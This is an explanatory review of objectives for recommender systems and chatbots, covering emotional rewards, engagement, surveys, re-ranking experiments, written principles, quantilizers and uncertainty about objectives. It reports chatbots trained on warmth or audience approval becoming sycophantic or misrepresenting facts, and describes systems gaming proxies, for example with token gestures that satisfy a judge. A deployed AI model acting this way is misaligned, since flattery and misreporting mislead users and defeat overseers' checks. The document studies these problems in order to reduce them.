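After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.4 points. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions, because the averages are lower.

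The researchers ran four checks for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest, and refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left an effect of 7.0 points. Telling three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, produced smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy. In the most important check, the researchers trained the same three models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on these conversations didn't by itself make the models less accurate.

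Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the evidence lacked a comparison with the original replies, which had no special style. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three small models on the original and warm versions. The table shows their results, averaged over the three models.

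| Test | Change with original replies (points) | Change with warm replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −7 | −7 |
| Common misconceptions | −7 | −6 |
| Medical exam questions | −5 | −5 |

Accuracy on these tests fell by about as much without the warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

Both results may be right, because they concern different models. Shi and colleagues used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, while Ibrahim and colleagues used cold training only on their three largest models. Small models seem to lose more from any retraining. For larger models, the cold comparison is still good evidence that warmth caused some of the damage, although a cold style may help accuracy for other reasons, such as leaving less room for padding. Training the larger models on the original replies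 would be a cleaner test.

Both experiments taught models to imitate a style rather than rewarding them for how people feel. Shi and colleagues also tried something closer to an emotional objective, rewarding a model for empathy along with the length and quality of its replies. The model's empathy rose, but its factual recall and honesty about its own beliefs fell. They call this result preliminary, and it comes from one training run with one small model.

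In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade another model's replies by values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, grading instructions that emphasised these values produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement (agreeing when the user needed correcting) than instructions that suppressed them. The researchers had picked the values most likely to have this effect, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Together, the experiments suggest that emotional rewards can reduce truthfulness somewhat, but the direct evidence comes from very small models and the measured effects are modest.

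### People who differ from the average

Maximising an average emotional rating can also benefit most people at the expense of a few. Suppose that 95 of 100 viewers rate a fireworks video at +2 and five, who have been in a war, rate it at −4. The average is +1.7, so the system chooses it over a river video that everyone rates at +1.5. If the system repeats this choice across thousands of videos, the same five people may be worse off every time.

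In 2006 Hibbard proposed weighting unhappiness more heavily than happiness. Counting unhappiness three times would lower the fireworks' score to 1.3 and put the river first. The designers would still have to choose the weight, and the system would still have to detect that the five people exist, which a model trained on the majority reactions of crowd workers might fail to do.

People also differ in how much emotion they show. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a person's face, so a system rewarded for smiles would gain little by pleasing someone who has it, and more by focusing on other people.

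Information about a user can make a chatbot more agreeable, which complicates the natural remedy of predicting each person's feelings separately. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points across 14 models. Including an earlier conversation also raised it, even when that conversation was with a different user, whereas long analytical text lowered it slightly.

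### The same predictions used for persuasion

A model that predicts how a message will make someone feel can also be used to choose messages for their effect. For example, a betting company that wants to win back a man who has closed his account could have a language model write 1,000 messages, use the emotion model to score each by how excited he is likely to feel, and send the highest-scoring one. The emotion model would be working exactly as designed, and the company would only have to change the target it optimises for.

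Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this danger. El and Zou's experiments provide some evidence for it, because their more effective training method also taught models to predict readers' comments. But that method differed in other ways too, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of prediction.

Advertisers can already test messages on real customers and keep the ones that work. Predicting emotional reactions would let them test thousands of messages in private, before anyone could see one and complain, and choose a different message for each person. A more accurate emotion model makes this problem worse, and improving the emotional objective doesn't help because the persuader isn't using it.

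### The cost of reading feelings

To predict feelings, a system needs records of them, and these are more intrusive than records of clicks. A camera that films a woman's face while she uses a video app also films her children when they walk past. Her reactions, which are harder to control than her clicks, could reveal that she is depressed, or attracted to women, before she has told anyone.

The European Union restricts some of this. According to Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*, its AI Act bans systems that recognise emotions from biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face or voice) in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for some medical and safety uses. A call centre couldn't score its workers' moods from their voices, and a school couldn't use cameras to look for bored pupils. Workplaces and schools are a good place to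 start because workers and pupils are in a weak position to refuse.

Much of the proposed remedy falls outside the ban. The ban doesn't cover a video app that someone uses at home, although other rules might. Because it concerns biometric data, it also doesn't clearly apply to a chatbot that infers a user's mood from what she types, and most recent empathy training imitates this text-based signal.

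A developer could avoid most of the intrusion by paying volunteers to report their feelings instead of recording its users. But the system would then be back to predicting an average viewer's reactions, and it would show fireworks to the five people who have been in a war, even though fireworks might distress them.

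## Which other objectives and safeguards have been tried?

A platform can learn something about what people value without filming their faces, because users already press buttons to complain about what it shows them. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used the "See less often" button on Twitter's notifications to infer how far each kind of engagement reflects value.

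### Inferring value from one trusted signal

The method treats value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each notification, and assumes that nobody presses "See less often" on one they value. Suppose people press it on 10 per cent of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on 1 per cent of the notifications they reply to, then they didn't value 10 per cent of those, which leaves 90 per cent that they did value.

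share without value = button presses after a behaviour ÷ button presses after the same behaviour when the notification has no value (both as rates)

The second rate differs between behaviours. People press the button more readily after clicking, because by then they know what the tweet is about. Suppose they press it on 4 per cent of the notifications they click. If they press it on 10 per cent of the notifications they don't value, which is the general rate, then 40 per cent of clicked notifications had no value. But if clicking raises that rate to 20 per cent, only 20 per cent had no value. When the researchers left this link out of their model, a click lowered the estimated chance that a user valued a notification from an assumed 50 per cent to 32 per cent. With the link included, a click raised it to 65 per cent.

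To estimate how often people click on things they don't value, researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that people valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's choices. They then fitted their model to three days of data from millions of users.

| What the user did | Inferred chance that they valued the notification |
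|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0% |
| Clicked it in the app | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 69% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Followed the link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

The model also takes account of how behaviours combine, which a formula that gives each behaviour a fixed weight can't do. A long stay in the app raised the chance to 91 per cent if the user had come in through the notification, but only to 64 per cent if they were already in the app when they clicked.

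The researchers tested only whether these inferences were plausible, not whether ranking by them made Twitter users better off. The figure for replies is a reason for doubt, because someone who replies angrily may want more posts to be angry about and never press "See less often". The model would then count his anger as value. The method gives designers a principled way to set the weights, but it can't detect a harm that users don't complain about.

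### Asking people and predicting their answers

Platforms can also ask a random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add the prediction to the ranking formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. Several of its authors worked for platforms, and much of the public evidence it cites comes from leaked Facebook documents.

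One platform's predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. That is low, but it can still help a ranker that chooses from many posts. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the 10% of posts with the highest predictions will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean on the answers people would give.

The wording of the question matters a lot. Participants had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Answers also cluster at the top of five-point scales, so YouTube offered mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also exploit the effects of wording. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

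In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer its "worth your time" survey, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. In a later test, it predicted which posts people would dismiss with the "X" in the corner. Using these predictions raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3 per cent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

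### Long-term retention

*Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that platforms' leaders care most about retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and would give up a lot of engagement to increase it. Engagement ranking does help retention. People whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day than people with a ranked feed. But Cunningham and colleagues use several company experiments to show that other signals can increase retention further.

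| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube added watch time to clicks | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures for a random group | Views up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |

Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. At that point, all three experiments would have favoured the version that did worse later. Some of the damage from engagement ranking may therefore come from deciding too early rather than from a real conflict between profit and quality. The evidence for surveys is weaker. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models was associated with better retention, but the review found no clear public evidence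 of this.

Better retention doesn't show that people benefit. Students, for example, keep using TikTok partly because their friends do. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", it surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in wellbeing between those with the new ranking and those without it. According to the review, ranking changes affect wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Narrower aims, such as reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, have worked better.

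### Re-ranking experiments

Researchers outside social media companies can now test new rankings with browser extensions that rearrange a feed as it loads. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version published in *Science*, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American users of X. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down for some people, added more of them for others, and left the control groups' feeds alone.

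| Outcome, compared with control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The researchers compare the size of the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Engagement didn't change significantly. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, which suggests that momentary feelings and lasting attitudes can respond differently to the same feed.

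In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects last. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, picked three winners and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers with one of the five algorithms or the normal ranking.

| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Effect on dislike of the other party |
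|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down posts with insults or moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Swapped in posts where liberals side with conservative views, or the reverse | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Swapped in political posts that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
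| Add News | Added posts from 95 news sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |

Averaged over all five, the index fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own. The researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes, so one result at p < 0.05 is modest evidence. However, all five estimates are in the same direction, and the average effect is close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

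The algorithms had no detectable effect on wellbeing or knowledge of the news, even when they added news. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. A platform that ranked by users' pleasure would probably reject both, although Add News reduced hostility as much as any other algorithm. The algorithm that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility without significantly worsening people's experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

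Time use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. X's normal ranking evidently did not maximize the time these users spent there, so a platform need not lose its audience by making its feed less divisive.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because it would also apply on phones and would reward writers for constructive posts. Writers would also learn what the classifier scores highly. A politician who knows that personal stories rank higher could use one to attack an opponent.

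### Letting users choose their own values

In these experiments, researchers decided what a good feed contains. A platform could instead ask each user what they want more of, such as local news or posts they can learn from, and have a language model score posts accordingly. In the audit of Twitter's ranking, a simple version based on people's answers about individual tweets reduced anger but also removed some opposing views.

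The main practical obstacle is that most people keep the default. When Meta let people hide the number of likes, 0.72 per cent did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform raised the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them more prominent. A language model could let people state their wishes in ordinary sentences, but people who don't use the existing controls may not do this either. Whoever sets the default will still choose the values behind most people's feeds.

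### Written principles for chatbots

A chatbot's developers can write down how it should behave and have a second model judge which of two replies fits the text better. Training then rewards the chatbot for replies like the chosen one. Anthropic calls its version of this method constitutional AI. One principle might be to help users consider the other person's side in a quarrel. The chatbot would then ask the woman who hung up on her sister what her sister might have heard, even if she would have rated a reply higher for taking her side.

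Written instructions can change what chatbots do. In simulations by de la Rosa and Madisetti, one added instruction removed most of the replies that affirmed delusions. But poorly chosen principles can make a chatbot more sycophantic. When used in training, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grading instructions on empathy and social harmony slightly increased inappropriate agreement.

An instruction is also a weak defence when the reward favours breaking it. El and Zou told their models to stay truthful, but most of them misrepresented more after training on what won over an audience. Putting the principle into the reward should work better, though a chatbot could then learn to satisfy the judge with a token effort, such as asking one question about the sister before agreeing with everything the user says.

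A developer could check for this by measuring long-term benefit, such as whether people still think three months later that the advice was good. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but that promise doesn't show that the chatbot's behaviour changed. Such answers are hard to train on, because they arrive late and depend on much more than one conversation. They are more useful for comparing two finished chatbots, and keeping them out of training also prevents a chatbot from learning to inflate them. If the difference in wellbeing is 0.05 standard deviations, a comparison of final scores needs over 6,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

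### Revising the proxy at intervals

All these objectives leave something out, so designers may also want to limit how far a system pursues any one of them. One way is to penalize preference shifts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied another, in which designers pause the system at regular intervals and either give it a new proxy or switch it off.

Pausing alone isn't enough. Before the first pause, a system could destroy most of a feed's diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so in the worst case the designers do best to switch it off immediately. The researchers therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning it cuts an uncounted attribute only as far as it must to raise a counted one. They also assume that each additional unit of an attribute adds no more benefit than the one before, at no lower cost.

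Under these assumptions, the designers should build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. Near the starting point, any rise in that proxy also raises true utility. The designers must choose the attributes again before the system moves too far from that point, so a faster system needs more frequent revisions. This guarantees improvement but not the best outcome, which also requires the system to be able to hold every omitted attribute constant.

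The earlier recommender example shows how this works. Its attributes are ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community wellbeing (D), and whichever is scarcest adds the most utility for the resources it uses. The path below is one of several possible paths.

| State (A, B, C, D) | True utility | What the designers do next |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 | Have the system maximise A + B |
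| (4.6, 4.6, 4.6, 6) | 19.9 | Have it maximise A + D and hold B and C constant |
| (5, 5, 5, 5), after further revisions | 20 | Stop |

If the designers had never revised A + B, true utility would have ended at 14.1. But they can see at each pause how much community wellbeing remains, and they know how much they care about it. Real designers leave wellbeing out because they can't measure it well, and may not see that it has become scarce. They also need the freedom to act on what they see. Facebook's staff had to propose several times that the company cut the weight of "angry" reactions before it did.

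### Choosing at random from the best options

Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard a system optimises, because a test can miss a catastrophic proxy. Their example is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It ranks actions by their proxy scores and picks at random from the best fraction, q, instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 possible replies. The true value is 1 for 900 of them, 10 for another 99, and −100 for the last, which is a disaster. The proxy scores every reply correctly except the disaster, which it ranks first.

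| The chatbot picks at random from | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 replies | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| The best 100 | 1% | 8.9 |
| The best 10 | 10% | −1 |
| The best one | 100% | −100 |

A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of replies, so it can't make any reply more than 1/q times as likely as it would be if picked from all of them. If it picks from the best tenth, for example, the limit is ten times, which keeps a rare disaster fairly rare. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since choosing the best of ten drafts can't make any draft more than ten times as likely.

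This protection depends on ordinary choices being safe. Suppose people regret watching 200 of 1,000 videos, and those 200 have the longest watch times. A quantilizer that picks from the top 100 by watch time will then always show a video that people regret. Small risks also accumulate. A 1 per cent chance of disaster per reply becomes a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster over 100 replies. Designers must choose q without knowing how many disasters there are, and a cautious choice gives up some of the proxy score that competitors will pursue.

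### Keeping the system uncertain about its objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also cite a 2018 argument by Peter Eckersley that AI systems should always be somewhat uncertain about their objectives. In the recommender example, the system could assign a probability to each of several possible objectives and maximise their average, weighted by those probabilities.

| Objectives the system considers possible | State it chooses | True utility |
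|---|---|---|
| A + B for certain | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| A + B or A + B + C + D, equally likely | (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2) | 19.0 |
| A + B (99% likely) or A + B + C + D (1%) | (7.1, 7.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 14.3 |
| A + B or A + B + C, equally likely | (6.7, 6.7, 3.3, 0) | 16.7 |

Uncertainty about the objective helps a great deal when the system assigns substantial probability to the right one, but does almost nothing when nearly all the probability is on a wrong one. It also can't protect community wellbeing if none of the candidate objectives includes it.

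An uncertain system may also have a reason to ask before acting. Suppose an assistant calculates a 60 per cent chance that a user would welcome a plan, which she would value at 10, and a 40 per cent chance that she would hate it, which she would value at −20. Going ahead is worth −2 on average. Asking first is worth 5, which is 6 from the plans she would accept minus 1 for the interruption. But once the assistant is more than 95 per cent sure, its calculation favours acting without asking, even if its confidence is misplaced. Asking also works only if the answer reflects what the user values, and a student at one in the morning may well say yes to another video that she doesn't value.

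### How the objectives compare

Designers can combine these limits with any objective, but they still have to choose one or decide how to weight several.

| Objective | What it measures | When | What it omits | How a system can game it | Best evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Clicks, replies, watch time and visits | During use | Regret, and whatever people gave up to keep watching | Cliffhangers and outrage | Cunningham and colleagues report that it keeps more people coming back than a chronological feed |
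| Approval | Which replies users or raters prefer | Usually seconds after reading | Later effects, and mistakes nobody notices | Flattery and false confidence | In Gao and colleagues' experiments, moderate optimisation improved answers, as judged by another model |
| Stated preference | What people say they want or value | Before use, or after an item or session | Harms people don't notice, and the views of those who don't answer | Content that seems worthy, or helpful wording of the question | Facebook's "worth your time" test cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent |
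| Predicted emotion | How a model expects someone to feel | Before an item appears, or during a conversation | Truth, effort, and losses people get used to | Comfort without help, or replies that fool the predictor | Human readers preferred Wei and colleagues' chatbot, though its users were simulated |
| Written principles | How well a reply fits a text | Before the user reacts | Whatever the text leaves out, and how things turn out | Token gestures that satisfy the judge | In de la Rosa and Madisetti's simulations, an instruction cut replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8 per cent |
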